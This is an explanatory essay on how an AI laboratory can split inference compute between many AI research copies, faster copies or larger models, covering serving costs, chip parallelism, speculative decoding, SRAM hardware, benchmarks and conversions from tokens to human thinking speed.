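# Dividing inference compute between more AI researchers, faster ones and more capable ones

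## Three ways to spend the same compute

An AI laboratory can use its own models as researchers that write code, plan experiments, read the results and propose the next change. These models run on a limited number of specialised chips. The laboratory can use the chips to run many copies of a small model, fewer copies at a higher speed, or a larger and more capable model that produces text more slowly. Which choice yields the most research depends partly on the hardware, and partly on whether a problem can be split among separate workers and how long they must wait for experiments to finish.

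### Tokens, passes and parameters

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Reasoning models also write intermediate working before they answer, which OpenAI hides from the user but bills as output. A laboratory that uses such a model as a researcher therefore pays by the token for its thinking as well as for the finished report.

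A model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one *pass* through the model. During a pass, the chips read the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory and combine them with the text so far to compute the next token. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their compute per token depends on the number of *active parameters*, the ones used in that pass.

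The compute a model needs per token is roughly proportional to its number of active parameters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, rates Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 10¹⁵ operations per second. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so one H100 running at full capacity could produce about 7,000 tokens per second.

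No single user would see text arrive at that rate. Chips usually serve many requests in the same pass, and the number served together is the *batch size*. Erdil describes a hypothetical provider that serves a 70-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight H100s. Each user receives 70 tokens per second, and the machine runs at 15 percent of its capacity. If capacity means peak arithmetic speed, the machine produces about 8,600 tokens per second in total, enough for about 120 users at once.

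A *copy* is one running instance of a model, working on its own task, and N is the number of copies running at the same time (about 120 in the example, if each user has one). *Serial speed* is the rate at which one copy produces tokens, here 70 per second. *Throughput* is the combined rate of all the copies, here 8,600 per second. Serial speed matters more to a laboratory that wants to finish a single line of reasoning quickly, while throughput matters more to one with a thousand unrelated bugs to fix.

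### Compute for thinking and compute for experiments

AI researchers use computing power in two ways. *Inference compute* runs the trained models that act as the researchers. *Experiment compute* is used for the training runs and tests with which a researcher, human or AI, finds out whether an idea works. An AI researcher uses inference compute while it writes a training script and experiment compute once the script starts.

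Dean's forecast separates the compute used to run AI systems on research from the compute used for experiments. For 2024 it gives a leading laboratory 1 percent of its compute for the first and 4 percent for the second. By the end of 2027 the shares are 6 and 35 percent, with most of the remainder going to training runs, synthetic training data and paying customers. Dean labels these shares a best guess, and holds the first to 6 percent because a larger share would leave the laboratory with plenty of research labor but too little compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how the largest developers actually divide their compute between research, training and inference.

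A laboratory with a fixed amount of inference compute has to decide how to divide it between the number of copies it runs, their speed and their size. This question can be treated separately from the larger one of how much to devote to thinking and how much to experiments. Experiments matter here only because they take time, and a fast thinker may have to wait for them.

### The budget identity

An accounting identity ties the three choices together:

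compute spent per second = copies × tokens per second per copy × cost per token

We can measure compute use in chip-seconds, where one chip-second is one chip running for one second. The left-hand side is then in chip-seconds per second, which is a number of chips.

Suppose a laboratory sets aside 1,000 chips for its AI researchers. Its small model runs at 50 tokens per second and uses 0.001 chip-seconds per token, about what a model with 100 billion active parameters would use on H100s running at a fifth of their peak. Each copy occupies 0.05 of a chip, so the laboratory can run 20,000 copies. If it instead serves the same model four times as fast, and this doubles the chip time per token, each copy occupies 0.4 of a chip and the laboratory can run 2,500. If it instead runs a model ten times the size at half the original speed, each token takes ten times the original chip time, so each copy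 occupies 0.25 of a chip and the laboratory can run 4,000.

| Team | Tokens per second per copy | Chip-seconds per token | Copies | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, standard speed | 50 | 0.001 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Small model, four times the speed | 200 | 0.002 | 2,500 | 500,000 |
| Model ten times the size, half the speed | 25 | 0.01 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

All three teams use exactly 1,000 chips. The figures for chip-seconds per token are invented, but the identity holds for any values. It also holds in dollars, since chip time has a rental price. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) converts chip time to money by calculating how long a set of chips takes to produce a million tokens and multiplying by the hourly price. At the $5.50 per H100-hour used there, the small model at standard speed costs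 about $1.50 per million tokens. At the $2 an hour Erdil assumes, it costs 56 cents.

Halving the number of copies and doubling their speed would raise a laboratory's bill, because the cost per token in the identity is not constant. It falls as more copies share each pass, since a larger batch spreads the work of reading the parameters over more tokens. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites measurements by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. High serial speed tends to require small batches and spreading each model over more chips, which is why the fast team's tokens cost twice as much in the table.

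Dean's forecast describes a much starker tradeoff for 1,000 units of an inference chip that a laboratory might build for itself in 2027, running a model of 10 trillion parameters. If the chips hold as many copies as memory allows, they run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If each instance of the model is instead spread over ten chips and serves only ten copies, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but total throughput falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, so each token takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Dean has to assume that the links between chips do not slow the faster setup, so the actual loss of throughput could be larger.

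### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same options in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but not how much compute each requires. The third chapter distinguishes three forms that a mind far surpassing human ones could take.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a human brain simulated on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A *collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains, as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* paraphrases Bostrom's book. A *quality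 superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, roughly as humans are compared with other animals.

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A laboratory's options are milder versions of these, and the distinction applies even if nothing in the table above is superintelligent.

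The guide also concludes that ten minds are generally worse than one mind running ten times as fast. The ten help only if the task divides into parts, they spend effort communicating, and none of them finishes a step sooner than before. In the guide's example, a person at ten times the speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The best objection is that a group brings varied knowledge and approaches, but the guide does not count variety as an advantage of groups in general, because a single fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another.

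This argument seems right, but it shows only that a token from a fast copy is worth at least as much as a token from a slow one. It doesn't show whether the fast token is worth the extra compute. If faster tokens took no more compute, a laboratory would run its chips as fast as they could go and accept however few copies that left. On real hardware they do take more, so the compute that runs ten copies might instead run one copy at perhaps five times the speed, or even just twice.

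Bostrom distinguishes between the *direct reach* of the forms, meaning the tasks at which each excels, and their *indirect reach*, which is the same for all of them because any one could eventually build the others. For example, a team of fast small models might design a large one. The starting mix may therefore matter less in the long run than it appears to. But a laboratory with a fixed budget this year is choosing based on direct reach and how soon one form could build the others.

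In *Superintelligence*, an earlier essay with the same title as the book, Bostrom (2009) calls human brain power arguably the chief limit on the pace at which civilization develops. If the same is true of research inside a laboratory, more brain power in any form brings faster progress. But if the laboratory is short of experiment compute, as Dean forecasts, extra thinking of any kind would have diminishing returns.

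### Effective research labor

We can compare the three teams by their *effective research labor*. For any set of AI copies, this is the number of reference researchers who would produce the same research output. The reference researcher can be any fixed standard, such as a human engineer of a given skill or one copy of a given model at standard speed.

Tokens are easy to count, but the amount of useful work per token varies. The first team in the table produces twice as many tokens as the fast team and ten times as many as the large model, but it may not do more useful work. OpenAI's guidance to customers is that a lower price per token need not mean a lower cost per task, since models differ in how much reasoning they write before they answer. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, which tries to predict electricity demand from the amount of work that AI systems might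 take over, describes the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

Token counts still have a more limited use. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 could process in a day and divides it by the number that a human worker processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing, which gives about 7 million digital workers. Epoch AI restricts the figure to tasks that current AI systems can already do, and this restriction is decisive when comparing models of different sizes. If a small model fails at a problem however long it works, no number of its tokens can match a larger model that solves it.

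Which of two teams running the same model produces more research can depend on how well the work of parallel copies adds up. Suppose the 20,000 standard copies and the 2,500 fast ones never have to wait for experiments, so that a copy at four times the speed does four times the work. If the copies' work adds up perfectly, the fast team produces half as much research as the standard team, in line with its token count. But if copies duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, output might grow only with the square root of their number (a parallel exponent of one half). Having eight times as many copies then multiplies the standard team's output by only about 2.8, and the fast team produces some 40 percent more research with half as many tokens. To match the standard team, each of the large model's tokens must be worth ten of the small model's under perfect addition, but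 only about four and a half under the square root.

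## Why faster tokens cost more

The fast team in the table above used twice as much chip time per token as the standard team. Erdil's model explains why faster tokens take more chip time, and why a single copy has a top speed no matter how much a laboratory spends.

A GPU, the type of chip to which the H100 belongs, does arithmetic in its cores and stores the model's parameters in a separate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from which the cores have to read them in every pass. If several chips share one model, they also exchange partial results. Erdil divides the time for a pass into four parts:

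- arithmetic time, in which the cores multiply and add
- memory time, in which the parameters travel from HBM to the cores
- network transfer time, which grows with the amount of data the chips send one another
- latency, a fixed delay for starting any operation or message, even one that carries a single byte

These limits matter most when a model generates text. It can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they all already exist, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time.

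### One chip

Suppose a model has M parameters of p bytes each, and a chip reads B bytes per second from memory and performs C operations per second. If it serves b copies in each pass, Erdil gives

time per pass = max( p·M / B , 2·M·b / C )

chip time per token = time per pass / b

The first term in the maximum is the time to read every parameter once. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, which takes two operations per parameter for each copy. A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time is that of the slower process.

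Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the model for each token, while the arithmetic for that token takes 16 microseconds. A single copy therefore runs at about 206 tokens per second, and the cores are idle more than 99 percent of the time. A second copy uses the same parameters, so the chip can serve it in the same pass without slowing the first.

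The chip can keep adding copies for free until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. This happens at the critical batch size

b* = p·C / (2·B)

For an H100, with C at 10¹⁵, b* is about 303. The number of parameters cancels out, so b* doesn't depend on model size. With 303 copies, each still receives 206 tokens per second, but the chip time per token falls from 4.8 milliseconds with one copy to 16 microseconds. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost $2.69 with one copy and less than a cent with 303. Beyond 303 copies, each one slows down and the tokens get no cheaper.

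A single chip therefore offers almost no choice between speed and cost. A batch smaller than 303 makes tokens more expensive without making any copy faster. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 2 bytes per parameter, a ceiling of a few tens of tokens per second even on the HBM chip with the highest bandwidth. Real chips fall short of these ceilings. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one copy at a time and found that an H100 reached only 27 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much slower L4 reached 81 percent. It attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the host computer takes to launch each small program, or *kernel*, on the chip.

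Long texts also reduce the saving from large batches. Each copy keeps a record of the text it has read and written so far, the *KV cache*, which the cores must read in every pass. Copies can share the reading of the parameters but not of their KV caches. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), study cards for a lecture by Reiner Pope, includes the KV cache in the memory term above.

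Erdil works this out for Mistral Large 2, a model of 123 billion parameters, with 100,000 tokens of text per copy. Each new token requires reading 36 GB of KV cache, while the model's parameters take up 244 GB, so with more than seven copies the caches take longer to read than the parameters. Reading the caches costs about $6 per million tokens, however large the batch. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache, which should make reading it about six times cheaper. AI researchers are likely to work with long texts, as coding agents already do. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) found a median input of about 96,000 tokens in some 432,000 requests from coding agents.

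### Many chips for one model

To run a copy faster than one chip allows, a provider can split each of the model's parameter matrices across several chips. Each chip then reads only its own slice, so the reading time falls in proportion to the number of chips. But each chip also computes only part of the result, so the chips have to add their partial results together, in an exchange called an *all-reduce*, before the next step can begin. Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer, and Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so every token requires 320 of them in sequence.

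An exchange takes time even when the chips have almost nothing to send. If R chips pass their partial sums around a ring, the exchange takes 2(R − 1) hops of about one microsecond each. It is most efficient to cut the matrices along both dimensions, so with G chips each exchange involves about √G of them. If the batch size is b*, so that arithmetic adds nothing to the reading time, this gives

time per pass = 2·L·r·t·(√G − 1) + p·M / (G·B)

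where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the time for one hop. As G grows, the second term shrinks but the first one rises, so there must be a number of chips at which a pass takes the least time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

G* = ( p·M / (L·r·t·B) )^(2/3)

shortest time per pass = 3·(L·r·t)^(2/3)·(p·M / B)^(1/3) − 2·L·r·t

For Llama 3 70B, one H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read the parameters (if it had enough memory to hold them), and L·r·t is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio of these two times is about 133, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives 26 chips. The formula gives the following speeds and costs.

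| Chips sharing the model | Reading parameters (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second per copy | Chip time per token (one chip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 52 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 209 | 5.9 |

Running each copy on eight chips instead of one makes it more than six times faster and raises the cost per token by only about a fifth. Going from eight chips to 26 makes the copy another 50 percent faster but more than doubles the cost per token. With 52 chips, the copy is slower than with 26 and its tokens cost more than twice as much, so even a laboratory with unlimited money would stop at 26.

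Erdil applies the same formula to other models on H100s. The GPT-4 entry assumes the architecture that Patel and Wong attributed to the model in 2023.

| Model | Chips at the maximum | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (assumed architecture) | 173 | 56 |

These speeds assume short texts and no startup delay for an exchange. Erdil's complete model adds about 7 microseconds to start each exchange and 4 to launch each kernel, and it also counts the data that the chips send. Under the simple formula, a token at maximum speed costs only about three times the lowest possible cost. Erdil calls this unrealistic because the formula ignores network bandwidth. Exchanges take longer with a large batch because each one carries results for many copies. A provider that wants speed therefore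 has to use a batch well below b*, which leaves the cores mostly idle again.

Erdil's full model searches over batch sizes and numbers of chips for the cheapest way to reach each speed. The results form a *speed-cost frontier*, the lowest cost per token achievable at each serial speed on given hardware. The hypothetical provider in the previous section, which served each user 70 tokens per second at 15 percent of capacity, could hardly do better with ordinary one-token-at-a-time generation. For the same model and machine, Erdil finds an efficient setup with 127 copies at 69 tokens per second each, which also uses about 15 percent of peak arithmetic.

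### Larger models are slower

For large models, the time for the shortest pass is roughly proportional to L^(2/3)·M^(1/3). In practice, the number of layers grows approximately as the fourth root of the number of parameters. Substituting M^(1/4) for L gives M^(1/6)·M^(1/3), so the shortest time per token grows with the square root of model size. A model with ten times the parameters has a top speed about a third as high.

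Erdil checks this rule against measurements that Pope and colleagues made in 2022 on Google's chips. Their fastest times per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Starting from the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. A similar check uses commercial services on Nvidia hardware. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, both consistent with the fastest providers in 2024.

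The rule omits several factors that should slow large models further. Erdil warns against overstating the agreement, since the omitted factors seem to roughly cancel out. He states the rule for *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it does not carry over directly to models that use only a fraction of them.

Under the same formula, time per token depends on only the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth raises the top speed by only about 26 percent, because it does not shorten the exchanges. The gain is larger for long texts, since reading the KV cache takes up more of each pass.

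### The cost of speed without network delays

Erdil's model builds on Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), which measured speed as the time one pass takes, however many passes run in parallel. Steinhardt wanted to know how quickly AI systems could do research and development.

A matrix multiplication can be pictured as a block with three dimensions, one of which is the batch. The block's volume is the arithmetic, and its faces are the matrices that the chips have to read or send. Halving each dimension gives eight smaller blocks, which can be spread over eight times as many chips. Each chip then has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. If moving data limits speed, the pass takes a quarter of the time, so tokens come four times as fast. Using eight times the chips for a quarter of the time doubles the chip time per token, and so doubles the cost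 per token.

If cost per token is proportional to speed raised to the power η, then η is the *speed cost exponent*, and quadrupling the speed multiplies the cost per token by 4^η. If quadrupling the speed doubles the cost per token, η is 0.5, as it was for the fast team in the earlier table.

A laboratory can't keep buying speed on the same terms, because cutting the work into smaller blocks doesn't shorten the fixed delays. As a pass gets shorter, the delays make up more of it, and each further gain in speed costs more. η therefore rises with speed, even on the same hardware. In the table for Llama 3 70B, it is close to zero between one chip and four, because the simple formula ignores limits on network bandwidth, and about 1.8 between eight chips and 26. It becomes infinite at the maximum speed.

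### Several tokens per pass

A provider can get around part of this limit by producing more than one token in each pass. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. It accepts each one with a chance that depends on the probability each model assigns to it. At the first rejection, the large model replaces the rejected token and discards the ones after it, and drafting resumes from there. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone, so quality does not suffer.

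Erdil calculates that an average pass of the large model yields (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens if the small model drafts γ tokens at a time and the large one accepts each with probability α. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8 with five drafted tokens, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens. The gain in speed is smaller because drafting also takes time. Erdil estimates that using Llama 3 8B as the drafter makes Llama 3 70B 66 percent faster at the same cost per token, and makes the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 twice as fast. The fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B was beyond the frontier that Erdil calculates without speculative decoding, so its provider was probably using that or a similar technique.

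Speculative decoding helps because it produces several tokens each time the parameters are read from memory, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the best current versions give a gain of about a factor of three for writing at a fixed batch size, or 1.6 to 2 when the time for reading prompts is included. The gain disappears when the batch is so large that arithmetic is the bottleneck. Speculative decoding therefore makes fast tokens cheaper but does little for the slowest and cheapest ones, which lowers η.

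### Chips with the parameters on board

Some companies avoid HBM and keep the parameters in SRAM, the memory built into the processor. SRAM is far faster than HBM but takes up much more space per byte. Cerebras makes a single processor, the WSE-3, out of an entire silicon wafer, and Groq spreads a model over hundreds of small chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and now sells it.

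| Hardware | Memory for parameters | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB HBM | 3.3 | 24 ms |
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB HBM | 8 | 36 ms |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras WSE-3 in the CS-3 system | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 | 0.002 ms |
| Cerebras WSE-3 in the CS-4 system | 44 GB SRAM | 43,000 | 0.001 ms |

The Groq figures come from NVIDIA. Cerebras advertises 125 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for its wafer, but Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations. They put the real number at 15.6 × 10¹⁵. With that number, the formula gives a critical batch size b* of 0.74 at 2 bytes per parameter. Because b* is below one, the wafer can in principle use all its arithmetic for a single copy, whereas an H100 would use less than one percent of its own.

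In Erdil's model, splitting a language model over more GPUs makes a single copy faster up to an optimum, and using 26 chips makes it about ten times faster. Cerebras argues that a GPU provider can't close the speed gap by connecting more machines, since this only lets it serve more requests at once. In Erdil's model, that is true only beyond the optimum. *28th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) reports Cerebras's figures of 1,800 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B and 450 for the 70B version, and Willison saw 1,833 in the company's chat demonstration. Both of Cerebras's figures are nearly double the maximum that Erdil calculates for H100s running models of the same size.

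This is a small gain for more than 6,000 times the bandwidth. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one wafer, which has enough bandwidth to read the whole model over a million times per second, so something else must limit the speed. Groq's first generation of chips is a better test of Erdil's cube-root rule. These chips had 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, so by the rule they should be 2.9 times faster. In 2024, Groq was two to three times faster than the fastest provider on Nvidia hardware.

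The drawback is that a WSE-3 holds little more than half as much data as an H100, and its connection to other wafers carries only 150 GB per second, a sixth of what one current Nvidia GPU can exchange with its neighbors. Cerebras therefore puts successive layers of a large model on successive wafers, which pass only intermediate results along. Llama 3 70B takes four wafers. Every extra wafer adds a fixed delay to each token. To keep all the wafers busy, the provider also needs at least as many groups of copies as wafers, and the KV caches of all these copies have to fit in the same 44 GB per wafer as the parameters. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 20 wafers to handle texts of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at a time. The larger setup would cost more than $20 million.

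They estimate that the CS-4 will reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second per copy on leading models, compared with 2,000 for the CS-3 and a realistic 100 for Nvidia's current Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia reports that its Groq 3 system reached 3,400 tokens per second in a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, but that was on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model.

SRAM may not be the only way to reach such speeds. Kozyrakis (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculates that hardware designs can easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second per user if the delay in synchronizing chips falls to about one microsecond. He expects speeds beyond 10,000 to require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms. He also finds that systems based on DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, have a fundamental advantage in throughput per dollar and per watt. Kozyrakis works for Nvidia, which sells such systems, but Xie and colleagues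 also conclude that GPUs are well ahead on throughput.

### What benchmarks show

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, runs open models on many kinds of hardware and publishes their speed-cost frontiers in its InferenceX benchmark. At low speeds, the frontiers look much as the theory predicts. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a rack of 72 GB300 chips in May 2026. Each chip produced about 10,000 tokens per second whether users received 13 or 18 tokens per second each, so serving them at 13 instead of 18 saved nothing. Throughput fell when users were served faster than that.

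At higher speeds, the cost per token rises more steeply than it would with an exponent of 0.5. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describe one setup in which raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per GPU from about 5,900 to 200. The tenfold gain in speed made each token cost about 30 times as much, which corresponds to an average η of about 1.4.

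Memory bandwidth accounts for little of this. On a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the bandwidth would let a single copy of GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, run at up to 3,047 tokens per second. The best result with conventional software, on any hardware in the benchmark, was 256 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to latency from conventional software launching thousands of separate kernels and synchronizing the chips between kernels.

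A program called TileRT removes many of these delays by compiling all the steps of writing a token into one kernel that stays on the chip. It reached 494 tokens per second with GLM-5 on eight B200s. Erdil's complete model allows at most 215 on H100s for DeepSeek-V3, which is similar in size to GLM-5, even with speculative decoding. By the cube-root rule, the B200's higher bandwidth would raise that limit by only a third. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from delays that Erdil treated as unavoidable. Estimates of the maximum speed have risen before. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an older essay, put the shortest possible pass at about 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens per second.

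TileRT can serve only one request at a time on each server, so its throughput is low. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, it reached 340 tokens per second for its single user and a total of 160 per GPU. A conventional setup on GB300 chips served 12 users at 154 tokens per second each, with a total of 240 per GPU. TileRT was therefore more than twice as fast per user with a third less throughput, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but it suggests that the much higher exponent of conventional systems is partly due to software.

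Epoch AI compared its model of serving costs, which leaves out the delays between chips, with 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5. The cost model overestimated performance by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The fit improved once Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, and that each pass takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is close to the 27 percent measured on the H100, though it also reflects the time that chips spend sending data to one another. The 5-millisecond delay alone would limit a copy to 200 passes per second, so generating tokens faster than that would require speculative decoding.

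Longer texts also lower the batch size beyond which adding users brings no benefit. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 chips reaches this limit at about 870 simultaneous users if each sends 8,000 tokens, and at 130 if each sends 25,000.

Connecting more chips through a fast network lets each chip produce many more tokens when users are served at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compared two systems of the same chip generation at 125 tokens per second per user. The system that links 72 chips produced 4,130 tokens per second per chip, compared with 941 for the system that links eight. DeepSeek R1 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and such models are easier to spread over many chips.

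Erdil found that each new generation of Nvidia chips up to the H100 raised speed by about 25 percent at the same cost. The gains since then have been much larger, at least on the models in InferenceX. Xie and colleagues report that GB300 racks achieve 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second.

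## How many AI researchers a budget buys, and at what speed

Forecasts of automated research usually describe an AI workforce as a number of copies thinking at some multiple of human speed, which requires a conversion rate between tokens and human thought. If a person thinks at h tokens per second, a copy that writes v tokens per second is v/h times as fast, and N such copies do as much thinking as N·v/h people. The hardware determines N and v, but h has to come from elsewhere, and published figures for it differ by a factor of more than 30.

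### Human thinking speed in tokens

Dean equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second. The rate of 10 words per second appears in both *AI 2027* and *Counting AGIs*, which quotes an estimate that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel at that speed. By Dean's convention, those copies would think at human speed. *Counting AGIs* also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects the computing clusters projected for about 2027 to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

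Epoch AI used two rates to convert tokens into human work in its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers. The first assumes that people think at 380 words per minute, which is 8.4 tokens per second or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on software tasks compiled by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a human programmer an hour, which is 28 to 278 tokens per second of human work.

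| Exchange rate | Tokens per second for one person | Copy at 45 tokens per second | Copy at 230 | Copy at 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 words per minute (Epoch AI) | 8.4 | 5.3× human speed | 27× | 160× |
| 10 words per second (Dean) | 13.3 | 3.4× | 17× | 101× |
| 100,000 tokens per hour of work (Epoch AI) | 28 | 1.6× | 8.3× | 49× |
| 1 million tokens per hour of work (Epoch AI) | 278 | 0.16× | 0.83× | 4.9× |

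A copy running at 230 tokens per second is therefore 27 times as fast as a person when judged by words per minute, but slightly slower when judged by tokens per task. Tokens per task seem the better guide, because they measure how much text a model needs to do the same work, which is what a laboratory cares about, while words per minute measure only how fast a person thinks. But the tasks were software tasks, and the number of tokens a model needs relative to a person varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thought. Neither rate was measured on choosing the next experiment or working out why a training run failed.

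Dividing OpenAI's output by the thinking-speed rate gives 80 million digital workers, while dividing it by the task-based rate gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The calculation needs only total throughput, so Epoch AI could ignore how fast each copy runs.

These workers put in eight hours a day, but a copy can run around the clock, which Dean's speed multiples don't account for. A copy that ran nonstop at 17 times human speed would do about 52 human working days of work every day.

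Exchange rates based on writing also leave out reading, which is most of what agents do with text. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch. Assuming agents read 25 tokens for every token they write, that is about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. At 240,000 tokens per digital worker per working day, each employee has the equivalent of four digital workers. At the task-based rate, each has the equivalent of 0.125 to 1.25.

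Longer requests also reduce the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. A laboratory whose AI researchers used the longer requests could run only a fortieth as many of them at the same speed.

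Copies also have to wait for tools. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic passes every action of its internal agents through an automatic monitor before execution, usually within seconds. During a three-second wait, a copy that writes 230 tokens per second could have written about 700 tokens, and one that writes 1,350 per second about 4,000. If an hour of a programmer's work consists of 45 minutes of thinking and 15 minutes of waiting for tests to run, a copy that thinks 17 times as fast finishes in just under 18 minutes, so it is only 3.4 times as fast overall. A copy that thinks 100 times as fast would be 3.9 times as fast.

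### An error of a factor of three

Dean's main scenario for early 2027 has 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second. If people think at 13 tokens per second, each copy is 17 times as fast as a person, and together the copies do the thinking of 5.2 million people. If people think at three times that rate, each copy is 5.8 times as fast and the total is 1.7 million people. If they think at a third of it, each copy is 52 times as fast and the total is 15.5 million.

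An error in h doesn't affect the choice between more copies and faster copies of the same model as long as the copies never wait, because it changes every option by the same factor. Once they have to wait, the error matters. A copy takes 2.3 hours to do a 40-hour week of human thinking at Dean's exchange rate, but seven hours if the true rate is three times as high. If each week of thinking leads to a four-hour experiment, the experiment takes up most of the time at Dean's rate, while the thinking does at the higher rate.

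### Dean's workforce for 2027

Dean gives the leading laboratory 4,000 specialised inference chips for its AI researchers in early 2027. Each of these hypothetical chips has 60 times the silicon area of an H100, 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each, so a pass reads 5 TB of parameters. Dean fits 440 copies into the 11 TB left for KV caches, which works out at 25 GB per copy. If k chips share one instance of the model and serve b copies, the speed is

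passes per second = 720·k / (5 + 0.025·b)

This gives 45 passes per second with one chip and 440 copies, and about 1,350 with ten chips and ten copies. These are Dean's two extremes, and throughput per chip is about 15 times lower at the second.

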